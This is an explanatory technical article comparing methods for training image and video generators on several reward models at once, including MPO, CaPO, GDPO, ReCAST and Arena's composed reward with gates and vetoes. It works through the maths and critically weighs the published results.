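Xu and colleagues tested how ordinary DPO affects each quality. They generated images for 10,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts with SDXL, before and after training it with DPO on human preference pairs, and scored the images with VisionReward. Some of the 18 sub-dimensions improved and others got worse. The images looked better, but they were less safe and had more faults in human bodies.

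They blame trade-offs in the labels. When two qualities conflict, annotators tend to favour the same one, so the winning images are often worse on the other. DPO then makes the whole winning image more likely, including its faults.

Multi-objective preference optimization (MPO) changes only the choice of training pairs in direct preference optimization (DPO). The generator makes several images for each prompt, and VisionReward scores each image on every dimension. MPO keeps a pair if one image scores at least as well as the other on all dimensions, then trains the generator on those pairs with the usual DPO loss.

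MPO removes the weights between dimensions but not those within them, because each dimension score is itself a weighted sum. In VisionReward's total, almost any other advantage outweighs harm, whereas under MPO a deficit of 0.012 on the dimension that contains safety is enough to stop an image from winning. But that dimension also covers emotion, and one of the emotion questions has a weight of about 0.051, so a harmful image that evokes a more positive emotion can still score higher on the dimension and win the pair.

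Questions with a weight of zero don't affect dominance either, so an image with less realistic details can dominate one with more realistic details. In the video version, every pair ties on safety because all four safety questions have a weight of zero.

### How many pairs remain

In the main image experiment, each of the 63,165 prompts had eight images, which form 28 pairs per prompt, or about 1.77 million pairs overall. MPO kept 760,000 of them (43%), or about 12 per prompt. Only 96 prompts had no pairs left.

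This is far more than expected if the axes were unrelated. With five independent axes and no ties, each image has a 1/32 chance of winning on all five, so one image would dominate the other in 6.25% of pairs, or about 110,000.

Ties and correlation both raise the yield. Because the rule is "at least as good", a tie on an axis never prevents dominance. If two images tie on each of $K$ independent axes with probability $t$, the share of usable pairs is

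$$2\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)^{K} - t^{K}.$$

Correlation between the axes raises the share because an image that is better on one axis is then probably better on the others too. If the scores follow a bell curve and every pair of axes has a correlation of 0.5, the share is $2/(K+1)$. The table compares these cases.

| Number of axes | Independent, no ties | Independent, half of pairs tie on each axis | Correlation of 0.5, no ties |
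|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 71.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 18.2% |
| 18 | 0.0008% | 1.1% | 10.5% |

Frequent ties alone could explain the 43%, but both causes probably contribute. Most of VisionReward's dimension scores add up a few yes/no answers, so ties must be common. Two images almost never tie on alignment, though, because VQAScore is a continuous number. If MPO treats alignment like the other dimensions, nearly every winner has a higher VQAScore than the loser but may only tie with it on the other four dimensions.

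The share of pairs kept falls quickly as axes are added. The video experiments fit this pattern, with nine dimensions in VisionReward's video version. The team generated four videos for each of about 22,000 prompts, which makes about 132,000 pairs, and MPO kept roughly 9,400 of them, or 7%. In at least one of the video experiments, the team also required a minimum gap in the total score, which may have reduced the number further.

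Scoring errors also remove pairs. Suppose one image is better on every axis, but the reward model gets the order wrong 10% of the time on each axis, independently. The pair is then kept 59% of the time with five axes and 15% with 18. Adding axes describes preference more fully but makes it harder to detect when one image is better on all of them.

### Results for images

The main experiment compared MPO with DPO on two other sets of pairs, one of human choices from Pick-a-Pic and one ranked by HPSv2. Each set had between 760,000 and 780,000 pairs. The table gives average scores on DrawBench, a set of test prompts.

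| Training pairs | CLIP score | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 0.273 | 5.463 | 0.282 | 22.25 |
| Human choices from Pick-a-Pic | 0.279 | 5.511 | 0.286 | 22.45 |
| Ranked by HPSv2 | 0.277 | 5.599 | 0.292 | 22.58 |
| MPO with VisionReward | 0.279 | 5.612 | 0.289 | 22.61 |

MPO has the best or joint best result on three of the four measures. The HPSv2 pairs do best on the fourth, HPSv2's own score, which is unsurprising because HPSv2 also chose those pairs. VisionReward's scores show a clearer lead for MPO. With MPO, composition rose from 0.755 to 0.894 and quality from 0.550 to 0.670, with smaller gains on fidelity and safety. But all four scores also rose with the HPSv2 pairs, which were not checked for dominance. With the Pick-a-Pic pairs, safety fell slightly, from −0.008 to −0.009.

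These comparisons change both the scorer and the selection rule. The first version of the VisionReward paper includes a fairer test, in which VisionReward ranked the pairs for both methods. Ordinary DPO used 780,000 pairs with a gap of at least 0.014 in the total score, and MPO used 760,000 pairs in which one image dominated the other. The two methods tied on CLIP score and HPSv2, and MPO scored higher on Aesthetic Score (5.719 against 5.664) and PickScore (22.505 against 22.227). DPO's PickScore was slightly lower than the original generator's. The paper reports only one result for each method, so a repeat might give a somewhat different gap.

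Human annotators also compared the images and preferred those from MPO most often. They were asked to consider composition, quality, realism, safety and alignment together, so their choices don't show whether each of these improved.

### Results for video

A second experiment tested different definitions of dominance on the video generator CogVideoX-5B. Stricter definitions leave fewer pairs, so the team lowered the minimum gap in the total score until each definition gave about 5,000 pairs. The weighted total score therefore still affected which pairs the generator was trained on.

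| Winner must be at least as good on | Minimum gap in total score | VisionReward score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 4.303 |
| The total score only (ordinary DPO) | 0.8 | 4.515 |
| Every dimension (MPO) | 0.6 | 4.573 |
| Every sub-dimension | 0.5 | 4.539 |
| Every question | 0.4 | 4.514 |

MPO by dimension raised the score by 0.270, about a quarter more than ordinary DPO did. DPO gained less even though its pairs had been selected for a larger gap in the score that the test measures. DPO also lowered alignment, the kind of trade-off that MPO was designed to prevent, while MPO raised it. The stricter definitions did worse than MPO by dimension, perhaps because they forced the team to accept pairs with smaller differences. For sub-dimensions, the first version of the paper reports 4.514 instead of 4.539, so the order of the lower rows is uncertain.

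VisionReward both selected the pairs and gave these scores. A generator that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also score well.

In the human evaluation, which used the smaller generator CogVideoX-2b, Xu and colleagues report that MPO with VisionReward raised the win rate by about 27% over the original generator. It also clearly beat MPO with VideoScore, another reward model for video. These results are independent evidence that training on VisionReward improves videos. But people did not compare MPO with DPO trained on VisionReward's total score, so the results don't show whether the dominance requirement itself helps.

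The scores for the smaller generator also contain a warning:

| Dimension | Original | After MPO with VisionReward |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.272 | 0.309 |
| Dynamic content | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| Physics | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Preservation | 0.584 | 0.661 |

Dynamic content fell by almost a quarter, even though no winning video should have scored lower on it than the loser. Dominance constrains only the training pairs, so the generator's output can still get worse on an axis. If many pairs tied on dynamic content and the winners were steadier, the generator could have learned to make steadier videos with less movement, and nothing in the loss would have prevented this.

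### One vote for each scorer

Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *BalancedDPO*, settle conflicts by majority vote and so don't have to discard any pairs. Each scorer $r_k$ votes for the image it ranks higher:

$$s_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_k(c,x^1) \ge r_k(c,x^2),\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_k s_k\Big).$$

If $s$ is 1, the first image becomes the winner for DPO. The scorers include CLIP, HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score. Their scales no longer matter, because each contributes only a vote.

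Voting still assigns weights, since every scorer counts equally. In the table of invented scores, E beats A by two axes to one, so a majority vote would train the generator to prefer the less safe image. HPS, PickScore and Aesthetic Score all respond strongly to how an image looks, so together they could outvote CLIP on alignment. With four scorers, a vote can also end in a tie. The formula then gives 0, which favours neither image, but according to the accompanying text, the second image wins unless the first has a majority.

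Majority votes across axes can even contradict one another. Suppose three images score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on three axes. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by two votes to one. No set of rewards can match all three results, so the labels don't fit the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO.

On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the trained generator had win rates of 85.2% according to HPS, 78.4% according to CLIP and 69.4% according to Aesthetic Score, which were 14 to 20 points above the rates for Diffusion-DPO. These three scorers were among those used to compare images in the training pairs, so the results show that the generator did well on several of them at once, but are weaker evidence of what people would prefer. Tamboli and colleagues also replaced DPO's frozen reference with the current generator from time to time, and report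 that this contributed to the improvement.

### Learning from the best and worst fronts

Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO), which Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, developed mainly at Google, first converts each reward into a win rate. The generator makes $N = 16$ images for a prompt, and the calibrated reward of image $i$ is its average predicted chance of beating the others:

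$$R_{\text{ca}}(x_i,c) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\big(r(c,x_i) - r(c,x_j)\big).$$

All rewards then lie between 0 and 1. CaPO draws the winner of each pair from the Pareto front and the loser from the lower front, the images that dominate no other image.

This rule is looser than MPO's, because the winner need not dominate the loser. In the invented example, the lower front is B and D, so CaPO could pair C as the winner with B as the loser, although B is better aligned. CaPO uses the fronts only to choose pairs. It then averages each image's calibrated rewards with equal weights and trains the generator to match the difference between the two averages. If the image from the upper front has the lower average, the target is negative and training favours the image from the lower front.

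The team trained SDXL on three rewards: MPS for overall preference, VQAScore for alignment and VILA for aesthetics. They compared the fronts with two alternatives. One paired the images with the highest and lowest sums of calibrated rewards. The other merged the parameters of three generators, each trained on a single reward.

| Method | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
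| Highest and lowest sum | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| Merged generators | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| Upper and lower fronts | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Choosing pairs from the Pareto fronts gave the best results on all three rewards. But once the rewards shared a scale, choosing pairs by their plain sum had already produced most of the gain on each. Training on several rewards matters more than how the pairs are chosen. When the team trained SDXL with CaPO on VILA alone, its images won 83.1% of comparisons on aesthetics but only 49.6% on alignment. With all three rewards and the fronts, they won 79.2% on aesthetics and 54.6% on alignment. SDXL's score on GenEval, which wasn't one of the training rewards, rose from 0.55 to 0.59.

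### Pareto selection in reinforcement learning

Parrot, which a largely overlapping team had presented in 2024, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning by training on the non-dominated images. *POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the worst images, those that dominate no other. It is for pictures that contain specified lettering, where making the text more accurate often makes the picture look worse. For each prompt, the generator makes 16 images, and three rewards rate the lettering, the match with the prompt (CLIP) and the overall appeal (HPS v2.1). Images in neither group get an advantage of zero, so they don't affect the update.

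Each remaining image still needs a single advantage that combines the three rewards. An image with perfect lettering and the worst appearance in its group can belong to both sets, since it dominates no other image and none dominates it. Only the combined advantage then determines whether training makes it more or less likely.

POCA also orders the prompts from easy to hard during training. The table shows results for the two changes separately, measured on the English part of a benchmark for lettering. Sentence accuracy is the share of texts that come out entirely correct.

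| Training | Sentence accuracy | CLIP score | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 70.4% | 0.8827 | 0.2624 |
| GRPO with an equal-weight sum | 72.5% | 0.8970 | 0.2708 |
| Pareto selection | 73.8% | 0.8996 | 0.2700 |
| Pareto selection and ordered prompts (POCA) | 76.5% | 0.8985 | 0.2694 |

Pareto selection improved sentence accuracy by 1.3 points over the weighted sum, and ordering the prompts added another 2.7. HPS fell slightly at both steps. POCA's generator therefore doesn't dominate the one trained on the weighted sum, since its lettering is better but its images are slightly less appealing according to HPS. The 22 participants in a human study still preferred POCA on text accuracy, prompt following and aesthetics, so the drop in HPS may not reflect anything people could see.

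### Moving images towards the front

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weighted sum has another flaw when it is used with one target for all prompts. The highest achievable reward differs from prompt to prompt. If the target is out of reach for a prompt, the generator can only get closer to it by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

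Their method gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and the Pareto front of their scores becomes the target. During training, optimal transport matches the scores of new images to points on the front at the lowest total cost, and the gradient of that cost moves the generator towards those points. GPT-4o inspects the images at intervals for signs of reward hacking. If it finds any, the team drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Later in training, each image's target is the set of current images that dominate it.

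Scale matters again because the method compares two lists of scores by their squared distance. If one reward varies ten times as much as another, it contributes about a hundred times as much to the squared distance, unless the developers rescale it first.

Ba and colleagues measure success by the Joint Domination Rate, the share of images that beat the original generator's on every reward. If training had no effect and the rewards were independent, the rate would be 25% for two rewards and 6.25% for four. Their generator, based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, reached 48.0% on the two rewards that GPT-4o had retained, ICT for alignment and HP for the image's appeal. The best alternative, training on HP alone, reached 36.2%. With CLIP and HPS added, the rates were 17.1% and 13.7%.

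So five images in six failed to improve on at least one reward. The generator won 85.2% of comparisons on HP but 43.6% on CLIP. The loss on CLIP may be harmless if CLIP underrates detailed images, as the same team argued earlier, but it is still a trade-off between axes. Ten annotators preferred the new images to the original generator's in 76.3% of comparisons, and to those from a weighted sum of the four rewards in 79.6%. The win rate against training on HP alone was 61.3%.

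### When the axes truly conflict

Dominance can't rank two images when each is better on a different axis, even if people would easily agree on which is better overall. For example, most people choosing between the two jazz club pictures for a concert poster would pick the one with correct lettering. MPO would discard the pair, losing the evidence that lettering matters more than atmosphere on a poster.

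The filter also discards more pairs for some prompts than for others. A prompt for a bowl of fruit rarely forces a choice between axes, so it may yield 20 usable pairs out of 28. A prompt for a crowded poster with three lines of text may yield two. The generator then learns mostly from easy prompts and has the fewest training pairs for prompts where the axes conflict most. Taking the same number of pairs from each prompt would reduce this imbalance, but would also discard many usable pairs from the easy prompts.

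After training, any image the generator produces for the poster still resolves the conflict, but in a way nobody has chosen. The result depends on which axes happened to differ in the remaining pairs and by how much, and on what the original generator tended to do. A weighted sum at least makes the tradeoff between axes explicit.

The difficulty grows as generators improve. Ba and colleagues point out that several rewards can rise together while images are far from the Pareto front, but near the front, raising one usually lowers another. Adding axes has a similar effect. Of 16 images with independent scores and no ties, on average about 6.5 lie on the front with three axes and about 12 with five. When most of a generator's images are on the front, few of them dominate one another, and the score differences in the remaining pairs may be no larger than the reward model's errors.

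## Combining several rewards inside reinforcement learning

POCA still had to turn three rewards into one advantage for each image. Any reinforcement learning method with several rewards has to do this, because an update can only make an image more or less likely. Developers can add the rewards and compute one advantage from the total, or compute an advantage for each reward and add those. They can also switch a reward off for some prompts, or cancel it when an image has a particular fault. These choices affect what the generator learns, even if every weight is 1.

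### Adding rewards before or after normalising them

Suppose a generator makes four images for a poster prompt. Reward A is 1 if the lettering is correct, and reward B is 1 if the colours match the request.

| Image | A | B | Sum | Advantage from the sum | A normalised | B normalised | Total of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.73 | −1.00 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
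| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

The first three images have the same total reward, so training favours them equally. If the developer normalises each reward separately before adding them, image 1 scores highest because it is the only one with correct lettering.

The tie isn't necessarily a mistake. A developer who gives A and B the same weight has declared them equally valuable, and images 1, 2 and 3 each earn one of them. Separate normalisation overrides that decision and makes a reward worth more when few images earn it. If a share $p$ of the images passes a yes/no reward, normalisation puts a passing image ahead of a failing one by

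$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a group of 24 images, this gives the following values.

| Images that pass | Normalised score if passed | Normalised score if failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 4.80 | −0.21 | 5.00 |
| 23 | 0.21 | −4.80 | 5.00 |

Dividing by the spread therefore acts as a weight, which increases the reward for rare successes and the penalty for rare failures. This weight changes as the generator improves during training. When correct posters go from 1 in 24 to 12 in 24, the value of correct lettering falls from 5 to 2, even though nobody has changed the chosen weights.

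This can help, since a reward the generator seldom gets is often the one it most needs to improve on. But it also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If all 24 posters contain spelling errors and the judge wrongly passes one, that poster gets a score of 4.80 for its lettering.

### Multi-GRPO and GDPO

*Multi-GRPO* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) normalised each reward separately for image generation in December 2025. A month later, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analysed this method in more detail for language models and named it Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). Work on images has since adopted the name. *APE* (2026), for example, uses GDPO to train a system that improves prompts for image generators.

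GDPO computes

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the outputs for one prompt. It then rescales these totals over the whole batch of prompts, so adding another reward doesn't make the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues' main argument is that normalising a sum of rewards destroys information. For example, two groups might each contain two outputs, scored with two yes/no rewards. The better output earns one reward in the first group and both in the second, while the other output earns none in either group. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum gives both groups the same advantages, although the lead is twice as large in the second. GDPO makes the advantages in the second group twice as large as in the first.

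Another example from Liu and colleagues doesn't work. Of three outputs, two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so the sum is 1 for all three and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO's advantages are also zero.

The GDPO experiments all use language models. In one, a small model was trained to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. It got 29.4% of AIME competition problems right with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its answers were too long with GDPO. Before training, the model had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers exceeded the limit, so GDPO shortened the answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

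In a further experiment with a larger model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

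An image developer could apply the same rule to the teapot and the cup, and count aesthetics only if alignment reaches a threshold such as 0.9. The beautiful picture without the cup would then score 0.5 instead of 1.4, and the plain picture with both objects would win with 1.3. The developer would no longer need a very large alignment weight, but would have to choose the threshold.

Lyu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts that specify words and the colour they should appear in. The three rewards, each with a weight of 1, measured the accuracy of the lettering, its colour, and overall quality according to PickScore.

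| Training | Lettering | Colour | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 0.814 | 22.24 |
| Flow-GRPO on the summed rewards | 0.943 | 0.947 | 22.59 |
| Multi-GRPO, averaging the three advantages | 0.938 | 0.952 | 23.31 |
| Multi-GRPO, adding the three advantages | 0.955 | 0.984 | 23.78 |

Summing the rewards hardly raised PickScore, because its scores vary much less than those of the other two rewards. Multi-GRPO tripled the gain in PickScore and lost only half a point on text rendering.

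Multi-GRPO also generates groups of training images that share their first denoising steps and then branch off, which gives a better estimate of how good those early steps were. In an ablation, branching alone raised PickScore only modestly, and separate normalisation raised it further, so the normalisation probably explains much of the gain.

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether the team divided the total advantage by three. Leaving out the division triples every advantage, which improved lettering and colour by more than switching from Flow-GRPO to averaged Multi-GRPO had changed them. Differences between ways of combining rewards can therefore partly reflect differences in update size. This is another reason GDPO's rescaling over the batch is useful.

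### ReCAST: different rewards at different steps

A reward's weight normally applies equally to every denoising step. But the early steps determine the layout and the late ones the fine detail, so a reward for the number of objects may be more useful for training the generator early on. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, September 2026) keeps the total weight of each reward fixed and spreads it unevenly over the steps.

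To find out when a reward is informative, they take images from a stronger generator, add noise up to step $t$, and let the generator in training finish each picture several times. Let $m_t$ be the average reward of the finished pictures. With heavy noise, little of the strong image survives, and $m_t$ is close to what the weaker generator achieves by itself. With less noise, more of the strong image survives and $m_t$ rises. The gain at a step is

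$$\Delta_t = \log m_{t-1} - \log m_t,$$

where step $t-1$ has slightly less noise than step $t$. A large gain means that the step decides much of the final reward. Chen and colleagues divide each reward's gains by their average and exponentiate them. They then rescale the resulting table until each reward has its chosen total and all steps have the same total.

For example, let lettering and aesthetics have a total weight of 0.5 each, with only one early and one late step. Suppose the gains for lettering, divided by their average, are 1.6 early and 0.4 late, and those for aesthetics are 1 at both. The result is:

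| Reward | Early step | Late step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Aesthetics | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Aesthetics is equally informative at both steps, but most of its weight moves to the late step because lettering has taken up the early one. Similarly, in the real measurements, the gains for lettering, GenEval and ImageReward were concentrated in the early, noisy steps, while the gains for CLIP score, HPSv2, PickScore and Aesthetic Score were spread almost evenly.

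The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on CLIP score, HPSv2, PickScore and either a lettering reward or GenEval. They compared ReCAST with ordinary fixed weights in 15 pairs of runs, using five sets of weights and three random seeds for each. In the lettering setting, ReCAST had the higher total reward in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and its average was 2.920, against 2.867 for fixed weights. Four reward models not used in training also scored its images higher in 11 to 13 of the comparisons, and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose its images 57.2% of the time.

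In the GenEval setting, the training rewards were practically tied. ReCAST scored higher on the four outside reward models in only 9 or 10 of 15 comparisons, and if each comparison were a coin toss, 10 or more wins would occur about 15% of the time. The timing of rewards seems to matter somewhat, at least for lettering. ReCAST does not help choose the totals, which the developer still has to set.

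### Arena's composed reward

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) combines most of the ideas in this section. The team works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where users vote between images from two anonymous generators. Some of the team also worked on ReCAST. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on three axes.

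The preference reward is a VLM with 27 billion parameters, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to predict about 5 million votes from the leaderboard. The votes cover images from more than 100 generators. The team repeated the experiments with PickScore in place of the VLM.

**Faithfulness.** Gemini 3 Pro wrote a checklist for each of the 10,000 training prompts, averaging 18 questions. During training, another VLM answers them, and the score is the share of yes answers. Some questions depend on others. If the answer to "Are there skulls in the image?" is no, the answer to whether the skulls are tiny also counts as no.

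A separate checklist of constraints covers things that should not be in the image, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. One of the study's examples shows why it is needed. The prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preference and faithfulness added a solid wooden toy horse, which made the toys easier to recognise but wasn't what the user wanted.

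The team normalises each axis separately. Unlike GDPO, they use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, which contains 24 images for each of 48 prompts. With $z$ for the normalised scores, the reward is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}.$$

All three weights are 1. The factor $g$ is a gate, and the bar over the preference score indicates that a veto may have changed it.

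Extra detail is a fault in some pictures but welcome in others. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, may be pleased to find flowers beside it. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the gate $g$ is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. This switches the constraint axis off for neutral prompts, even those that explicitly rule something out. About 31% of the training prompts are strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases. They considered 122 of the prompts strict, and Gemini labelled 22 of those neutral or open.

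**The veto.** After a first round of training, the team examined 205 of the generator's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They wrote a detector question for each. To detect the drift, the VLM compares the new image with one that the original generator made for the same prompt. If a detector finds an exploit, $v$ is 1 and otherwise 0, and the preference score becomes

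$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0).$$

Suppose an image scores 1.2 on preference, 0.3 on faithfulness and −0.4 on constraints. Under an open prompt, its reward is the sum of the first two scores, 1.5. Under a strict prompt, the constraint score is included and the reward is 1.1. If the image also contains garbled text, the veto cancels the 1.2 and the reward under the strict prompt falls to −0.1. The veto leaves negative preference scores unchanged. Avoiding an exploit adds nothing to the reward, so the generator can't collect reward by satisfying the detectors.

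A weakness of the published formula is that a score counts as positive if it exceeds the batch average, whereas training compares images for the same prompt. Suppose the images for one prompt have preference scores of −0.2, −0.6 and −0.9, and the first contains garbled text. Because these scores are negative, the veto changes nothing, and the garbled image keeps the best preference score. If the scores were 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9, the veto would move the garbled image from first place to last. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, so the strength of the veto is partly arbitrary. Subtracting each prompt's average before applying the veto would fix this.

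### What the composed reward achieved

The team trained one generator without vetoes and a second one with them, then averaged the parameters that training had changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each generator's images with those of the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 repeated the comparison. The table gives win rates in percent, so 50 means no improvement. Where a reward includes preference, the preference score comes from Arena's own model.

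| Training reward | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted combination of older scorers, in five stages | 29.0 | 39.6 |
| Faithfulness alone | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference alone | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Preference, faithfulness and gated constraints | 64.2 | 56.1 |
| The same with vetoes | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 57.2 |

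When Ban and colleagues trained the generator on preference or faithfulness alone, it improved little. Training on preference alone produced generic embellishment and left out requested content, while training on faithfulness alone washed out detail. Combining the two clearly improved on the original generator and accounted for most of the total gain. Adding gated constraints brought another 5.3 points with Gemini as the judge, but only 0.4 with GPT-5.4. The paper's text gives the Gemini gain as 7.1 points, which doesn't match its table.

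The experiments don't isolate the effect of using a simple weighted average, though the study presents these results as evidence against it. The weighted baseline in the first row uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP score, adds GenEval and lettering rewards in some stages, and trains partly on other prompts. Any of these differences could explain its 29.0%. A proper test would use the same three axes and change only the weights or the normalisation, but the study includes no such run.

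The tests of the gate, the veto and the averaging are much better controlled. The following table gives win rates with each preference model.

| Variant | Arena, Gemini | Arena, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 52.0 | 49.9 |
| Constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 61.1 |
| Exploits as an added penalty | 52.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
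| Exploits as a veto | 63.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Average of two versions from one run | 64.4 | 54.7 | 56.1 | 56.8 |
| Average of the runs with and without vetoes | 66.0 | 57.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

The gate helped in all four columns, though by only half a point in one. With PickScore, applying constraints to every prompt was worse than using no constraints, which gave 57.7% under Gemini, apparently because the generator learned to leave out harmless background detail. This is good evidence that an axis can do harm on prompts where it doesn't apply.

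The veto beat the added penalty by 9 to 17 points. But the generator trained without any measure against exploits had a 64.2% overall win rate under Gemini, and the veto didn't raise it. The veto did increase the share of wins due to cleaner text, from 3% to 9%.

The added penalty may have done poorly partly because it was too large, and a smaller one might have done much better. Ban and colleagues tested it only with a weight of 1. If they normalised it like the other axes and 2% of images contained an exploit, each exploit would have lowered the reward by about 7 points, several times the usual range of a normalised preference score. The veto, by contrast, can never lower the reward by more than the image's own positive preference score.

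Averaging the parameters of two generators works best when they fail on different prompts. The run without vetoes clearly lost to the original generator on 204 prompts and the run with vetoes on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. With PickScore, averaging these two runs beat averaging two versions from one run by 5.5 points or more. With Arena's preference model, the lead under Gemini was only 1.6 points, and this comparison is weak evidence because the team merged the parameters slightly differently for the two averages.

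### How strong the evidence is

The judges' win rates have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. That covers chance variation between prompts but not between training runs, because Ban and colleagues trained each variant only once. The ReCAST experiments used the same reinforcement learning method, and their training runs varied considerably. In their GenEval setting, the average HPSv3 score of the generators trained with fixed reward weights had a standard deviation of 0.95 between seeds, more than the 0.56 difference between the two methods.

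For every variant, the team also saved five versions during training and reported the one that did best on the 1,000 evaluation prompts. This favours all the variants to some extent, so it inflates the win rates more than the differences between them. On 791 prompts from MMRB2 that were not used to choose the versions, the final generator won 60.1% of comparisons, down from 66.0% on the evaluation prompts. On the MMRB2 prompts, gated constraints added less than a point to preference and faithfulness.

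Gains were smaller with GPT-5.4 as the judge than with Gemini for every successful generator trained with Arena's preference model. Gemini models had written the checklists, labelled the prompts and rewritten the evaluation prompts, so a Gemini judge might apply the same standards. Shared standards can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 gave some of the PickScore generators higher win rates than Gemini did. The judges also disagreed about which preference model was better. Gemini favoured the final generator trained on Arena's 5 million votes, and GPT-5.4 favoured the one trained on PickScore, which anyone can download.

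More votes helped, according to Gemini, but with diminishing returns. The first round of training reached 53.7% with a preference model trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with all of them.

The strongest evidence comes from human votes on Arena's leaderboard, where FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1132.8 to 1202. On the usual Elo scale, this 69-point gain means people would choose the new generator's image over the original's about 60% of the time. The version before averaging had scored 1190, but that 12-point difference is within the leaderboard's margin of about 13 points. A second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

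These votes were blind and came from real users, so they are much better evidence than another model's verdict. However, the preference model learned from earlier votes on the same site, and the result shows only that Arena's users thought the generator had improved, not that other people would agree. Arena also runs the leaderboard, so it has an obvious interest in publishing a record there. The team plans to release 1,000 of its training prompts. With these prompts and PickScore, the final generator still won 61.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini, so outsiders should be able to check at least part of the result.

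### Whether equal weights are neutral

Ban and colleagues kept every weight at 1 across two preference models and two generators, so they did not have to search for good values. But the balance between axes still depends on other decisions that work like weights.

The number of axes affects how much fit to the prompt counts. For a strict prompt, two of the three axes measure it, and for other prompts one of two does. If the team had split faithfulness into objects and lettering, with a weight of 1 each, fit to the prompt would have counted for more for every prompt. Overlap between the axes also affects the weighting. For a logo with the name "MaurzTV", both checklists include the name, the round shape and the empty background, so these requirements count twice, while the request for science-related elements counts once.

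The checklists also give some parts of a prompt more weight than others. A prompt for a colouring page asked for moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. An image without the skulls fails three of the 16 faithfulness questions, because one question is about their size, while an image without the moons fails two. The skulls count one and a half times as much as the moons because the user described them with an adjective.

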